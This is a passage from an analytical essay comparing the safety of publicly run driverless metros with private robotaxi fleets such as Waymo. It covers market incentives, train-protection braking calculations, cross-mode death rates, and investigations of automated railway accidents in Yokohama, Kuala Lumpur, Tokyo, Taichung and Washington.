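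Regulators more often have to decide about the next expansion, and the calculation is much less reliable there. The 841 figure comes from five metropolitan areas, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways, so it can't show how the cars will perform in a snowy city or at 65 miles an hour. Past averages are also a poor guide to the risk of a rare fault or a cyberattack that affects thousands of identical drivers at once. The harm from delay is roughly proportional to the miles lost, so a narrow restriction, such as one on streets near schools while engineers fix a problem with school buses, gives up very little.

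### Racing and investor pressure

Private companies have reasons to hurry that a metro operator lacks. Smith and Wansley explain that a robotaxi company with more riders has shorter empty drives between trips, so the largest network has lower costs. Competitors may struggle to catch up with the first company to build a large network.

The fear of ruin restrains a valuable company more than a less valuable one. Suppose that launching six months early is worth $200 million to a company but adds one percentage point to the chance of a crash that destroys it. At Waymo's valuation of $126 billion, the added risk costs its owners $1.26 billion, so they are better off waiting. For a start-up worth $2 billion, it costs only $20 million, so its owners are better off launching, even though the danger to pedestrians is the same. Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap in incentives if insurers charge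 the riskier company more.

Having a lot to lose doesn't guarantee care either. Uber and General Motors were both large companies with famous brands, yet an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and GM's Cruise failed five years later. Defenders of the market can fairly reply that Cruise has gone and the more gradual Waymo leads the industry, but the market removed Cruise only after the harm. And because Waymo is the survivor, its record makes private companies in general look more careful than they are.

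Investors may push even a careful company to expand too fast. When Waymo announced its $16 billion in funding, it said it was preparing for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026. That same month, Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported the company's target for the year. At the time, federal investigators were examining its cars' behavior near stopped school buses in Austin and a collision with a child in Santa Monica. Tekedra Mawakana, the co-chief executive, said that a software release had addressed the bus problem but wasn't a total fix, because each situation with a bus is different. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reported that the company then enlarged five service areas within a week in October.

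The best reply is that expansion brings the safety benefit to more people, provided the cars stay as safe as they have been. Alphabet has also tolerated large losses, which suggests that Waymo doesn't need to rush launches to survive. Waymo added nine metropolitan areas between February and October, which is fast but well short of 20. Neither fact shows whether commercial pressure affects the Safety Board. The mileage caps the board has set and the launches it has refused would be much better evidence, and Waymo could publish both.

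### When reputation works

Reputation, like accountability to voters, only works on failures that people find out about. Near misses and narrowly passed tests usually stay inside the company, and Smith and Wansley point out that companies generally decide which driving data to keep. Cruise's conduct in 2023 shows that a company can be tempted to hide even a serious failure.

Waymo's openness is a partial answer, but the injury rates it publishes come from crash reports that the federal regulator requires. Without that requirement, a company with a bad record could stay silent, and riders would have trouble telling it apart from one that valued its privacy. Reputation therefore works better alongside compulsory reporting than as a replacement for it.

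Waymo's record also doesn't show that its competitors are safe. Waymo combines cameras with radar and laser sensors and relies on detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, and each company writes its own software. The estimate of the harm from delay uses Waymo's crash rate, so it gives no reason to hurry a company whose cars have driven few rider-only miles. Nobody knows whether delaying such a company would cause injuries or prevent them.

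After a crash, the public may not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. If one company's accident turns voters against all robotaxis, its careful competitors suffer part of the harm, and the careless company has less reason to prevent the accident than it should. Safe companies therefore have a commercial interest in strict rules for everyone. Waymo says it hopes its readiness criteria will guide industry practice and regulation. Common standards would protect Waymo from other companies' mistakes, but they might also make it harder for newcomers to compete.

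### One dominant company

Smith and Wansley worry most that a single company could control the industry. Developing a driving system costs billions, which favours companies that can spread the expense over many cities, and riders prefer the network with the shortest wait. By late 2025 Waymo had 22% of the app-based ride market for trips within San Francisco. Uber and Lyft can't raise fares much today because people can drive themselves or take a train. A robotaxi monopoly would have more power to raise them if its success had led people to give up their cars and cities to cut their bus routes.

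They also argue that keeping several companies in business can improve safety. Engineers whose managers reject an idea can take it to a competitor, so the industry tries more approaches. Companies may also develop different ways of testing, and one company's tests may reveal problems that another's miss. If hackers disable one fleet, another can keep running. Two independently developed systems might eventually work together in one car, each compensating if the other fails, much as airliners carry backup systems. This last benefit is speculative because nobody has yet shown that such a combination would work for robotaxis.

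Smith and Wansley's remedy is to let any qualified company enter the market and put as many cars on the road as it likes, because investors in a challenger to Waymo need to know that it may compete for the whole market. They would also ban contracts that lock riders in, since a newcomer that covers only part of a city can win single trips but can't replace a subscription that covers all of it.

More competitors could mean more racing, so Smith and Wansley separate permission to compete from proof of safety. In California, the motor vehicle department can examine a company's testing record before allowing deployment, and the utilities commission then admits companies that hold the department's permit. Companies can compete on price and service once a public authority has decided that each is safe enough.

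A dominant company would weaken that authority's strongest sanction. A regulator can suspend one of four robotaxi companies and leave riders with three others. If most of a city depended on one fleet, suspending it after a bad crash would strand people who no longer owned cars, and the company would know that the regulator was reluctant to do it. The threat of losing a permit, which is central to the case for trusting private operators, would then be least credible against the company with the largest fleet.

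## The case that the track matters more than the owner

The cases for public and for private operators both rest on the assumption that an operator's incentives largely determine how safe its vehicles are. A third explanation is that incentives matter much less than where the vehicles run. Running a driverless train safely on a closed guideway, a track that no road crosses and people cannot easily reach, is far easier than running a driverless car safely on a street. If the task is easy enough, any competent operator will manage it, so a city's good record with driverless trains is weak evidence that cities are careful.

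The engineering half of this explanation is uncontroversial. *Automation of the rail* (Stene, 2018) explains that automation has mostly stayed on metros because main-line railways have much more complicated surroundings.

### How train protection works

Automatic train protection keeps the track ahead of a metro train empty, so the train does not need to recognise another train in front of it. To do this, the system must locate every train. Older signalling divides the line into fixed sections called blocks and detects only whether a train is somewhere in a block, so it has to treat the whole block as occupied. In newer radio-based systems, each train calculates its own position and reports it continuously. The system then adds a margin to the train's length in case the position is slightly wrong.

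Trackside computers use these positions to set each train's limit of movement, the point it must not pass. With fixed blocks, the limit is the edge of the last empty block. With radio, the limit can be just behind the train in front and move forward with it.

The train's computer works backwards from the limit to find how fast the train may go. This produces a braking curve, which predicts how the train's speed will fall over distance once it brakes. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the calculation for ETCS, Europe's standard protection system for main lines, and metro systems use the same principle. Several times a second, the computer calculates the train's stopping distance under worst-case assumptions. When the train reaches the last point from which it could still stop in time, the computer applies the emergency brake, whatever the driver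 is doing. Some older systems brake a train only after it has passed a red signal, which the agency suggests can be too late.

A train needs fresh permission to keep moving. If it loses the radio signal, it can go no further than the last point it was cleared to reach, and many systems slow or stop it sooner. Staff may then have to move trains under backup procedures they rarely use, which is one of the riskier moments on an automated line. Train protection has occasionally failed, but it normally stops the train when information is missing.

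The agency gives the example of a three-coach train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) down a 1% slope. Its emergency brakes normally slow it by about 1.3 m/s², which would stop it in about 760 m on level track (44.4² / (2 × 1.3)). But ETCS alerts the driver 2,107 m before the stopping point.

| What the distance allows for | Metres |
|---|---|
| Normal emergency braking on level track | 760 |
| The downhill slope | 77 |
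| Wet rails and brakes weaker than normal | 454 |
| 3.5 seconds for the brakes to take full effect | 156 |
| Error in the measured speed | 81 |
| 13 seconds for the driver to respond | 578 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | 2,107 |

Without time for a driver to respond, the stopping distance is about 1,530 m, still twice what the train would normally need. The body that manages the track chooses how cautious to be about the brakes. In this example, it accepts a one in 100 million chance that the brakes will perform worse than assumed at each emergency stop on dry rails. Metro trains are slower, and a driverless one at 80 km/h with the same brakes, slope and allowances would need about 420 m, compared with 190 m for a normal emergency stop on level track.

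These margins reduce the number of trains a line can carry. In Philadelphia, drivers used to drive trolleys through the city-centre tunnel by sight. When the transit authority introduced radio-based train control there, journeys at first took much longer and fewer trolleys could get through. But the system prevented collisions that driving by sight could not.

### People on the track

Train protection does not detect a person on the rails. In March 2025 a passenger fell from the platform at Ickenham, on the London Underground, and lay on the track for about two minutes before an arriving train struck them. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Fatal accident at Ickenham London Underground station* (2026) records that the train then stopped normally at the platform. The branch's *Annual Report for 2025* describes a similar death at Stratford, on the Jubilee line, where trains drive themselves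 with an operator in the cab. Investigators raised the issue of how well operators of automatic trains stay alert.

Platform doors prevent such falls. Stene calls the doors the dominant safety measure on fully automated lines and reports that nearly 80% of the stations on those lines had them. Track sensors like Nuremberg's protect people less than doors do, because they help only if the train is still far enough away to stop.

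### Why a street is harder

Cars can stop in a much shorter distance than trains, because steel wheels have little grip on steel rails. But driving on a street is harder to automate, because nobody can guarantee that the road ahead will stay clear.

A robotaxi that is travelling at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the car hits them at about 44 km/h, even if its software makes no mistake. It would have to drive at no more than 20 km/h to be certain of stopping for anyone who steps out from behind a parked van 5 m ahead. A metro train never travels too fast to stop within the stretch of track known to be clear. Applying that rule strictly on a busy street would slow traffic almost to a crawl, so a robotaxi has to predict who is likely to step out, with some risk of being wrong.

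A train also has only one path, so its computer controls only its speed, while a car has to choose a path among other road users who are choosing theirs. A metro's trackside computers can hold back every other train on the line. No central authority can do this with every cyclist and human driver, so even if all the robotaxis in a city shared their positions, they would still have to predict what other road users were about to do.

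Stopping when unsure works much better on rails than on roads, because the protection system keeps the next train away from a stopped one and the passengers are usually safe where they are. Exceptions include a fire in a tunnel, when it may be better to reach the next station, and a long delay that leads passengers to force the doors and walk along the track. A car that stops in a traffic lane depends on the driver behind to notice. It may also block an ambulance or come to rest on a level crossing. Pulling over is often safer, but it requires more driving when the software's information about its surroundings is least reliable.

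Trams help to separate the effects of rails and a closed track, because they run on rails but share many streets with cars. The Office of Rail and Road's *Rail safety* (2025) counts 184 train accidents on Britain's trams, metros and other non-mainline networks in the year to March 2025, including 145 collisions with road vehicles. The London Underground had nine train accidents, all of them fires. Public bodies own most of Britain's tram systems as well as the Underground, so ownership explains the difference poorly. However, none of these accidents killed anyone. Tram drivers also mostly drive by sight, so the lack of train protection, as well as the open street, may contribute to the difference.

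Deaths on Europe's railways follow a similar pattern. Stene cites Eurostat figures showing that railway accidents killed 964 people in 2016. Of these, 907 died at level crossings or were hit by a moving train or something attached to it. Collisions and derailments killed only 55. The rate of fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre had fallen by 73% since 1990, while the rate of serious level-crossing accidents had barely changed.

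### How safe were metros with drivers?

If the track explains the safety of driverless metros, metros with drivers should also be much safer than cars. The London Underground is a good test because its trains have drivers. Three passengers died in accidents there in the year to March 2025, according to the Office of Rail and Road. Transport for London's *Travel in London 2024* (2024) puts travel on the Underground at 10,573 million passenger-kilometres in the previous financial year. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) counts 692 car occupants killed in 2024, or 2.7 per billion miles driven by cars. The table uses an assumed average of 1.5 people per car.

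| | London Underground | Cars in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers or occupants killed | 3 | 692 |
| Passenger-km, in billions | 10.6 | About 620 |
| Deaths per billion passenger-km | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Deaths including people outside the vehicle | 7 | 1,251 |
| Those deaths per billion passenger-km | 0.66 | 2.0 |

Travelling by car was about four times as deadly. The last two rows add four trespassers who died on the Underground and, for cars, everyone who died in a collision involving a car, whichever vehicle caused it. They exclude the 27 people who died by suicide or suspected suicide on the Underground. That is several times the number of passengers who died in accidents, so platform doors could save more lives there than any improvement in how the trains are driven.

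Three deaths are too few for a precise ratio, and one or six in a year would not be surprising. It is more telling that none of the three passengers died in a train accident. One died at the platform edge, one on the track and one elsewhere in a station.

Rail is also safer than car travel in records that cover longer periods and wider areas. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, British rail had 0.1 to 0.2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres each year from 2011 to 2021, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for cars. The International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics* gives rates of 0.09 for rail and 2.52 for cars in the European Union in 2019, a 28-fold difference. Scientific American reports a 17-fold difference between cars and passenger trains in the United States. Most of this rail travel was on main lines, which have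 more open track than metros, so a closed metro should be at least as safe.

The gap is also older than most automation. Hansard (1993), the record of Britain's parliament, gives 14.0 deaths per billion passenger miles in 1987 on the roads, a figure that covers more than cars, and 1.6 on the railways. London's automated Docklands Light Railway opened only that August, so nearly every train in the rail figure had a driver. The companies and cities that later removed the drivers did not create the gap, though they deserve some credit for keeping the railway safe without drivers.

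Official counts of serious injuries seem to contradict all this, but deaths are the better basis for comparison. In the same ministerial answer, rail had 103.4 people killed or seriously injured per billion passenger-kilometres in 2021, compared with 17.7 for cars. The figures in Hansard for 1991 work out at about 4 for rail, yet by 2011 the rate was 80. Rail travel did not become twenty times more dangerous in twenty years, so the two sets of figures must count different things. The most likely reason is falls in stations. On the main line, more than 90% of the passengers and members of the public whose injuries sent them straight to hospital were hurt in stations or at the platform edge. Rail casualties include people who trip on the stairs to a platform, while road casualties exclude those who trip on the way to a parked car.

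Buses are a more serious problem for the track explanation. They use ordinary streets, yet their passengers' death rate in the European figures was 0.24, far closer to rail's than to cars'. A heavy vehicle with a professional driver evidently protects its passengers well without a closed track, but it protects other people less well. In Britain in 2024, 45 people died in collisions involving a bus or coach, and only three of them were travelling in one. So a closed track may add only modestly to passengers' safety and do more to protect people outside the vehicle.

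A comparison from San Francisco suggests that travel by street remains much riskier than travel by rail even when software replaces the driver. The Next Mile's *Are Self-Driving Cars Safer than Public Transit?* compares Waymo with BART, the Bay Area's publicly owned metro, whose trains carry an operator. Allowing for empty driving, it estimates that Waymo's cars had 65% fewer airbag crashes per passenger mile than human drivers. Yet they had 0.331 crashes with at least a moderate injury per million passenger miles, ten times BART's rate of 0.033 for injuries and deaths. Most of BART's injuries came from assaults and similar events, so the gap in traffic risk is probably wider. The author works in public transport and acknowledges the bias. The estimate also uses rough assumptions, including 1.34 passengers per car and 40% empty driving, but no plausible change to them would remove a tenfold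 gap.

### Who chose the track?

A defender of public ownership can accept all of this evidence and reply that cities are safe operators because they were willing to pay for the safer system, including the guideway and the doors. Robotaxi companies chose the street, which costs them little to use, and other road users bear part of the risk. On this account, public ownership makes travel safe by providing closed track, so the two explanations are compatible.

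The death rates show that the safety of metros does not come from automation, but they cannot separate the effect of the track from that of its owner, because the Underground was publicly owned in 1987 and still is. The cost of new lines supports the reply. The Next Mile says transit systems face budget crises and prohibitively expensive expansions, and a company that needed to recover its investment from fares would rarely dig a tunnel.

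Private companies built London's first underground lines, starting with the Metropolitan Railway in 1863, and a public corporation took them over only in 1933. The lines needed a separate track because a train that takes hundreds of metres to stop cannot share a crowded street, whoever owns it. A separate track is therefore weak evidence of how much its builder cared about safety.

Platform doors are better evidence of an owner's priorities, since a metro with drivers can run without them. Most Underground platforms have no doors after some ninety years of public ownership. In Paris, RATP ran Line 1 for about sixty years before it fitted doors there as part of a project to remove the drivers and cut costs. Public ownership did not lead either operator to install doors throughout its network, although it may have made doors easier to fund once automation required them.

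Better evidence would come from comparing operators that differ in either track or owner, but not both. If the track matters most, privately owned railways on closed track should be about as safe as public ones with similar equipment, and a city that runs robotaxis on its streets should have about as many crashes as a company using the same cars. If ownership matters in itself, the public operator should be safer in both cases.

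The claim that public owners choose safer infrastructure needs a different test. Researchers could compare similar metro lines under public and private owners, recording which installed platform doors before a regulator required them, and how soon. If private owners installed them just as readily, the choice of infrastructure would have little to do with public ownership. Comparing owners on open streets will have to wait until there are more public robotaxi fleets, but privately owned railways and privately run metros already have records to examine.

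## Accidents on driverless and automated railways

Train protection works only if its information about the trains and the track is correct. The table lists seven accidents on automated lines. Washington's trains had drivers, while the other six lines normally ran without them.

| Accident | Owner and operator | Harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka New Tram, October 1993 | City of Osaka | More than 200 injured | A train hit the buffer at a terminus |
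| Washington Metrorail, June 2009 | Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority, a public agency | 9 killed, 52 taken to hospital | A train hit a stopped train that the system had failed to detect |
| Yokohama Seaside Line, June 2019 | A company majority-owned by the city | 17 injured | A train left a terminus backwards |
| Kuala Lumpur, Kelana Jaya line, May 2021 | Prasarana, a state-owned company | More than 60 seriously injured | An empty train under manual control collided with an automatic train |
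| Tokyo, Nippori-Toneri Liner, October 2021 | Tokyo Metropolitan Government | 8 injured | An earthquake derailed a train |
| Shanghai Line 15, January 2022 | A city-owned company | 1 killed | A platform door trapped a passenger |
| Taichung Green Line, May 2023 | A city-owned company | 1 killed, 15 injured | A train hit part of a fallen crane |

Nobody appears to publish a worldwide count of accidents on GoA4 lines. UITP counts kilometres of line, and each country investigates its own accidents. The table therefore lists the better-known cases, and smaller accidents are surely missing. Three of the seven accidents happened in Japan, which may reflect Japan's detailed public reporting more than the safety of its trains.

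Public bodies own or control all seven operators, so the accidents show how public operators fail but can't show whether private companies would have done better.

### The train that left Yokohama backwards

The Yokohama Seaside Line had run trains without staff aboard since 1994. On the evening of 1 June 2019, a train with 25 passengers was due to leave the terminus at Shin-Sugita. It set off in the wrong direction and, about eight seconds later, hit the buffer at 25 km/h. The buffer was designed for impacts of no more than 10 km/h. The crash injured 17 passengers, 12 of whom needed more than 30 days of treatment.

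The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traces the crash to one broken wire. The train's motor controllers received the direction of travel through two wires.

| Outbound wire | Inbound wire | What the motors did |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Ran outbound |
| Dead | Live | Ran inbound |
| Live | Live | Stopped |
| Dead | Dead | Kept the previous direction |

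In the first car, the outbound wire rubbed against the edge of a steel beam whenever the train vibrated. After six years and about 522,000 km, the insulation wore through and the wire short-circuited and broke. This happened on an outbound trip less than an hour before the crash. The train finished that trip because the motors kept their previous direction, and it came back normally because the inbound wire still worked. When it was due to go outbound again, neither wire was live, so the motors kept running inbound.

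The station computer should have caught the error, but it checked another pair of wires, which selected the driving desk and correctly indicated outbound. In an earlier design, the computer checked the direction wires themselves. The operator and the vehicle maker changed this because a train that overshot its stopping point would have to back up slightly, and the computer would have treated that as a fault.

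Two other safeguards failed. A detector for backward movement compared the train's motion with the direction wires, so when both wires were dead it had nothing to compare the motion with. The protection against overrunning the end of the track relied on an antenna in the leading car. On an outbound train this was the car farthest from the buffer, so the antenna was still receiving a signal that permitted 40 km/h when the other end of the train crashed.

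A driver could probably have prevented the accident. If the train accelerated steadily over the 24.5 m to the buffer, and its emergency brakes could slow it at 1.3 m/s², a driver would have had about five seconds to notice the mistake and brake. Ishida and Yamamoto (2022), in *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, explain that the motor control followed the design of earlier trains with drivers. The designers kept this equipment although it was safer with a driver aboard.

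The operator and the vehicle maker held 32 design reviews, and another 31 meetings included the device makers. Investigators found that the companies had still understood important points differently.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible for the safety of the onboard devices? | Operator: the vehicle maker | Vehicle maker: each device maker |
| When did the motors use the remembered direction? | Vehicle maker: generally only when braking | Motor-control maker: when braking and when accelerating |
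| What was the backward-movement detector for? | Vehicle maker: stopping any unintended reversal | Detector maker: a secondary check that needed a direction signal |

The motor-control maker also assumed that another circuit would check the direction before the motors received the command to accelerate. The vehicle maker said that the device makers had supplied their specifications only near the end of the design work and had not pointed out the unusual features. It also said that they had kept some details as trade secrets. The vehicle maker had never designed this kind of vehicle. The operator was replacing its trains for the first time and had few staff and no design expertise. Its reviews had considered broken command wires in some circuits but not in this one. The prefectural governor approved the design about two months after the operator applied.

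The Yokohama accident weakens the argument, drawn from the model by Hart and colleagues, that a city can safely buy trains from private makers because it can test them. A test only covers failures that somebody has thought of, and none of the companies had thought of this failure. A company that builds and runs its own vehicles has fewer boundaries with other firms, but it has no outside buyer to question its work.

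Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers* reports that service resumed with about 60% of the usual trains and gentler acceleration. The transport ministry set up a council with Japan's seven driverless operators, which decided to change the motor-control software. The other six operators already compared several direction signals and kept a train from moving if the signals disagreed. The safety board asked the ministry to make the companies exchange design information properly.

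Japan had already had a similar crash in 1993, when an automated train in Osaka malfunctioned and hit the buffer at Suminoe Park station, according to grape Japan. The causes may have differed, but both accidents happened at the end of a line, where there is little track left for a train that goes too far or the wrong way.

### Recovering from a fault by hand

MalaysiaNow's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* describes how the recovery of a broken-down train went wrong in Kuala Lumpur on 24 May 2021.

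One of a train's two onboard control computers failed at 6:26 p.m. Staff emptied the train at the next station and sent it to the depot under automatic control. It was still on its way at 8:13 p.m. when the second computer failed, stranding it in a tunnel. The control centre could no longer move the train, so it ordered a driver to drive it manually to a nearby station and reset it there, but the driver went north instead of south.

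Controllers had been holding a train with 213 passengers at KLCC station to protect the broken-down train. They released it after about ten minutes without confirming that the broken-down train was back under automatic control. The two trains collided at 8:33 p.m. Malay Mail reports that more than 60 passengers had serious injuries and that six went into intensive care. Some accounts give a total of more than 200 injured, which includes nearly everyone aboard.

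The investigators found that both the driver and the control centre had ignored critical procedures. The driver had too little information about which section of track the train was on, and should have been reporting to the control centre regularly. The committee made 23 recommendations. Its chairman said there should have been a checklist for driving trains manually, because staff rarely have to deal with this failure.

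The committee's chairman was also the transport ministry's most senior official, so the government was investigating a company it owned. The committee was frank about the staff's mistakes but concluded that maintenance had been in order. The published account doesn't explain why two computers, one a backup for the other, both broke down within two hours.

Tokyo's controllers also tried to move a train without knowing its condition. *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake* (Ishida and Ogawa, 2024) describes a magnitude 5.9 earthquake on 7 October 2021. A controller pressed the emergency stop for all trains, but one travelling at about 49 km/h came off its concrete track, injuring 8 of its 29 passengers.

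The viaduct under the train was unusually wide and probably rocked from side to side. Ishida and Ogawa estimate that the vertical shaking was about nine times as strong where the train was as at the viaduct's centre.

The power cut out automatically after the earthquake. About ten minutes later, a controller, unaware that the train had derailed, had the power switched back on to bring it to the next station. Sparks flew from the power rails and smoke entered the cars. A passenger used the emergency phone to report the smoke and a person bleeding from the head.

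The safety board told Tokyo's transport bureau to keep the power off after a strong earthquake until staff had checked the trains and track, which would slow the recovery. Ishida and Ogawa also recommend cameras in the cars and an emergency stop that would be triggered by the earthquake warning instead of by a person.

Manual recovery is dangerous on ordinary railways too. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) lists a 1991 collision on the Shigaraki line that killed 42 people in its table of serious accidents, *重大な人的被害を生じた運転事故*. A faulty signal was stuck at red, and a train departed without the backup procedure for keeping trains apart. Automation may make this danger worse if staff seldom practise working without it.

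### Doors and fallen objects

Platform doors can also trap people, as one apparently did on Shanghai's Line 15 in January 2022. The OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* reports that the door trapped a woman and the train then struck and killed her. It attributes the train's departure to a manual override of the door's safety controls and adds that the emergency stop came too late.

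This is weak evidence, because the OECD's summary is AI-generated from news reports. Its title is also misleading. If somebody overrode the door controls, the automation started the train because a person had disabled the check that should have held it. Metros need an override like this, since one faulty door could otherwise stop a whole line, but staff who use it have to make sure that nobody is between the door and the train.

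On 10 May 2023, workers in Taichung were dismantling a crane on the 31st floor of a building site when part of it fell beside the metro line and onto the track. A train hit it 41 seconds later. Security staff at Feng-le Park station had seen the obstruction, but FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024) reports that the platform had no equipment for stopping a train. Staff on the train noticed the obstruction only after leaving the station.

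The operator's president told the city council that its risk assessments had not covered an object "falling from the sky" (Taipei Times, 2023). He said that the track was supposed to be absolutely clear, and that nothing similar had happened on Taipei's driverless Wenhu Line in 27 years. Railways that rely on a closed track are vulnerable to such objects because their train protection may detect only other trains.

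Taiwan's investigators attributed the collision mainly to improper operation of the crane and a lack of clear restrictions on building work beside the line (Taipei Times, 2024). They also found that emergency stop buttons on the platforms might have prevented it. The operator changed its policy on access to the trains' driving panels within days of the accident.

According to Taiwan Insight's *Public Safety At Risk* (2024), it was still unclear who was responsible for the accident even after reports by the safety board, the city and the labour authorities. Taiwan News (2024) reported that prosecutors later charged two workers with negligent homicide but none of the four companies involved in the building project.

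### Washington's failed train detection

The worst of the seven accidents happened on a Washington Metrorail line where every train had a driver. On 22 June 2009, a train under automatic control ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train.

Metrorail detected trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal along a section of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied when the receiver loses it. The design is meant to be fail-safe, because a broken wire would also stop the signal and make the section look occupied. But the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that one transmitter was also producing a stray signal, which reached the receiver through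 the metal rack that held both devices. The stray signal was so similar to the real one that the section looked empty even with a train in it.

The fault became dangerous on 17 June, when a crew replaced a part and had to turn up the transmitter's power. For the next five days, the circuit missed almost every train. Each train lost its speed commands as it entered the section, but momentum usually carried it into the next one, where detection worked again. On 22 June, congestion had slowed one train to about 25 mph, and it stopped inside the faulty section.

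The train behind stopped too, because the system still detected a train ahead. After 39 seconds, the train behind received a command to travel at 55 mph. The driver had no reason to doubt the command, since trains often paused for traffic and then moved on. She applied the emergency brake when she saw the stopped train, but it was too late to avoid a collision.

Metrorail had known about this kind of failure for four years. In 2005 a track circuit near Rosslyn station had failed to detect stopped trains, and drivers had narrowly avoided two collisions. An engineer learned of the near-collisions only by overhearing somebody mention them. Engineers then wrote software to search past data for trains the circuits had missed, and developed a better test in which technicians simulated a train in the middle of a section as well as near the end.

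Investigators interviewed six technicians and supervisors after the 2009 crash, and none of them knew about the 2005 instructions. The software was no longer being used. The new test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten. After a 1996 collision, investigators had also found that safety notices weren't reaching the staff who needed them. Metrorail then made employees sign for each notice, but it didn't check whether they understood or followed it.

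Crews also saw the circuit flickering between occupied and empty on 17 and 18 June, but left without fixing it. The control centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network, so its staff could hardly have picked out the important ones. A supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains".

The investigators listed the agency's lack of a safety culture as a contributing cause of the accident. Its chief safety officer had too little authority and too few resources. Managers gave low priority to faults in the train control system. Staff had no way to report safety concerns without risking punishment, and the agency tended to blame individuals for accidents. Three days after the collision, a presentation to the agency's board covered injuries on escalators and in car parks but left out progress on the problems that safety audits had found.

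The manufacturer also contributed by failing to provide a maintenance plan that would have detected the stray signals. Some of the harm was avoidable even after detection failed. In 2006 investigators had asked Metrorail to replace its oldest cars early or strengthen them. Metrorail said strengthening them wasn't feasible and planned to keep them until 2014. One of them crumpled in the collision and lost about 63 feet of the space that protected its occupants.

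This is strong evidence that public ownership is not enough to make an operator careful. Metrorail had no investors or competitors pressing it to compromise on safety, but it was still under pressure to keep trains moving. Passengers notice delays but not an unreliable track circuit, so political accountability did little to get the circuit fixed.

Outside supervision was also weak. The Tri-State Oversight Committee of Washington, Maryland and Virginia lacked the authority to force changes, and the Federal Transit Administration could not legally regulate safety directly. A 2012 law gave the federal agency more authority, but it didn't take over supervision until October 2015, after another passenger had died in an electrical fault near L'Enfant Plaza station that January.

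The federal takeover was temporary, and the three governments had to create a stronger local regulator. They missed the February 2017 deadline, and the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) then withheld some of their transport funding, according to its *FTA WMATA Oversight Timeline*. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission took over in March 2019. According to the FTA's *FTA Ready to Transfer WMATA Metrorail Safety Oversight* (2019), the commission is legally and financially independent of Metrorail and can enforce its safety plans. The FTA released about $48.5 million in withheld grants and said that Metrorail had completed 188 safety improvements under FTA supervision.

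The new commission also examines less serious accidents. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *W0397 W0398 Collisions at or Near Minnesota Ave Station* (2025) reviews Metrorail's investigation of three collisions with equipment and structures that were too close to the track. Metrorail had switched to manual driving after the 2009 crash and didn't permanently restore automatic driving on all its lines until June 2025.

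### An estimated injury rate

The Yokohama line's record allows a rough estimate of how often driverless trains injure passengers. The operator told reporters that the 2019 crash was the line's first accident since opening. By then, the line had run without staff aboard for about 25 years. The estimate assumes 50,000 passengers a day throughout, close to ridership before the accident, and an average trip of 5 km on the 10.8 km line.

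| Yokohama Seaside Line, 1994 to 2019 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Passenger trips | 456 million |
| Passenger-km | 2.3 billion |
| Passengers injured in train accidents | 17 |
| Trips per injury | 27 million |
| Injuries per billion passenger-km | 7.5 |

This is less than half the British car figure of 17.7 for 2021, even though the car figure counts only deaths and serious injuries. Neither figure includes falls on the way to the vehicle.

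One accident is very little evidence of how safe a line is. If accidents happen at random, a line with one crash in 25 years could have a true rate anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high. At the upper end, the line would be more dangerous than a car. But choosing a line because it is known for a crash makes driverless trains look worse than they are, so a fair estimate would need to include the many lines that have never had a crash.

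A worldwide rate would be even less reliable, because nobody knows how many injuries are missing from the list of known accidents. No driverless metro accident as serious as the one in Taichung seems to have made international news from 2024 to 2026, which is encouraging but doesn't replace a proper count.

*Incident 847* in the AI Incident Database describes a test of a street tram in St Petersburg that AI was reportedly driving. The tram's main and emergency brakes reportedly both failed, and it injured several pedestrians, who would not have been in its way on a closed track.

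### Is ordinary automatic running safe?

Some of the seven accidents, such as those in Yokohama, Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai, suggest that automatic running is safe in itself and that the danger comes from badly coordinated design, manual recovery and doors. The others do not fit this pattern.

The Kuala Lumpur accident fits this pattern well, and so does the Shanghai accident if the OECD's summary is right. The Tokyo accident fits partly, because the controllers made the situation worse during the recovery, but the earthquake had derailed the train in normal service. The trains in Yokohama, Osaka, Taichung and Washington were also in normal automatic service when they crashed, although the Yokohama crash came from a design failure.

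The immediate causes of the Washington accident were a defect in the equipment and the failure to test for it, rather than a failure of coordination. The faulty circuit combined parts from two manufacturers, but investigators rejected this as the explanation. They found the same kind of stray signal in 82 other circuits made entirely from one company's parts, while 26 circuits with mixed parts showed no detection problems.

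Manual working may still be much more dangerous per hour than normal running. Staff had taken control or overridden a safeguard before two of the seven accidents. If railways spend 0.1% of their operating time in that condition, which is only a guess, the accident rate per hour would be about 400 times as high as in normal running. At 1%, it would be about 40 times as high. Reducing the number of breakdowns would therefore improve safety as well as punctuality.

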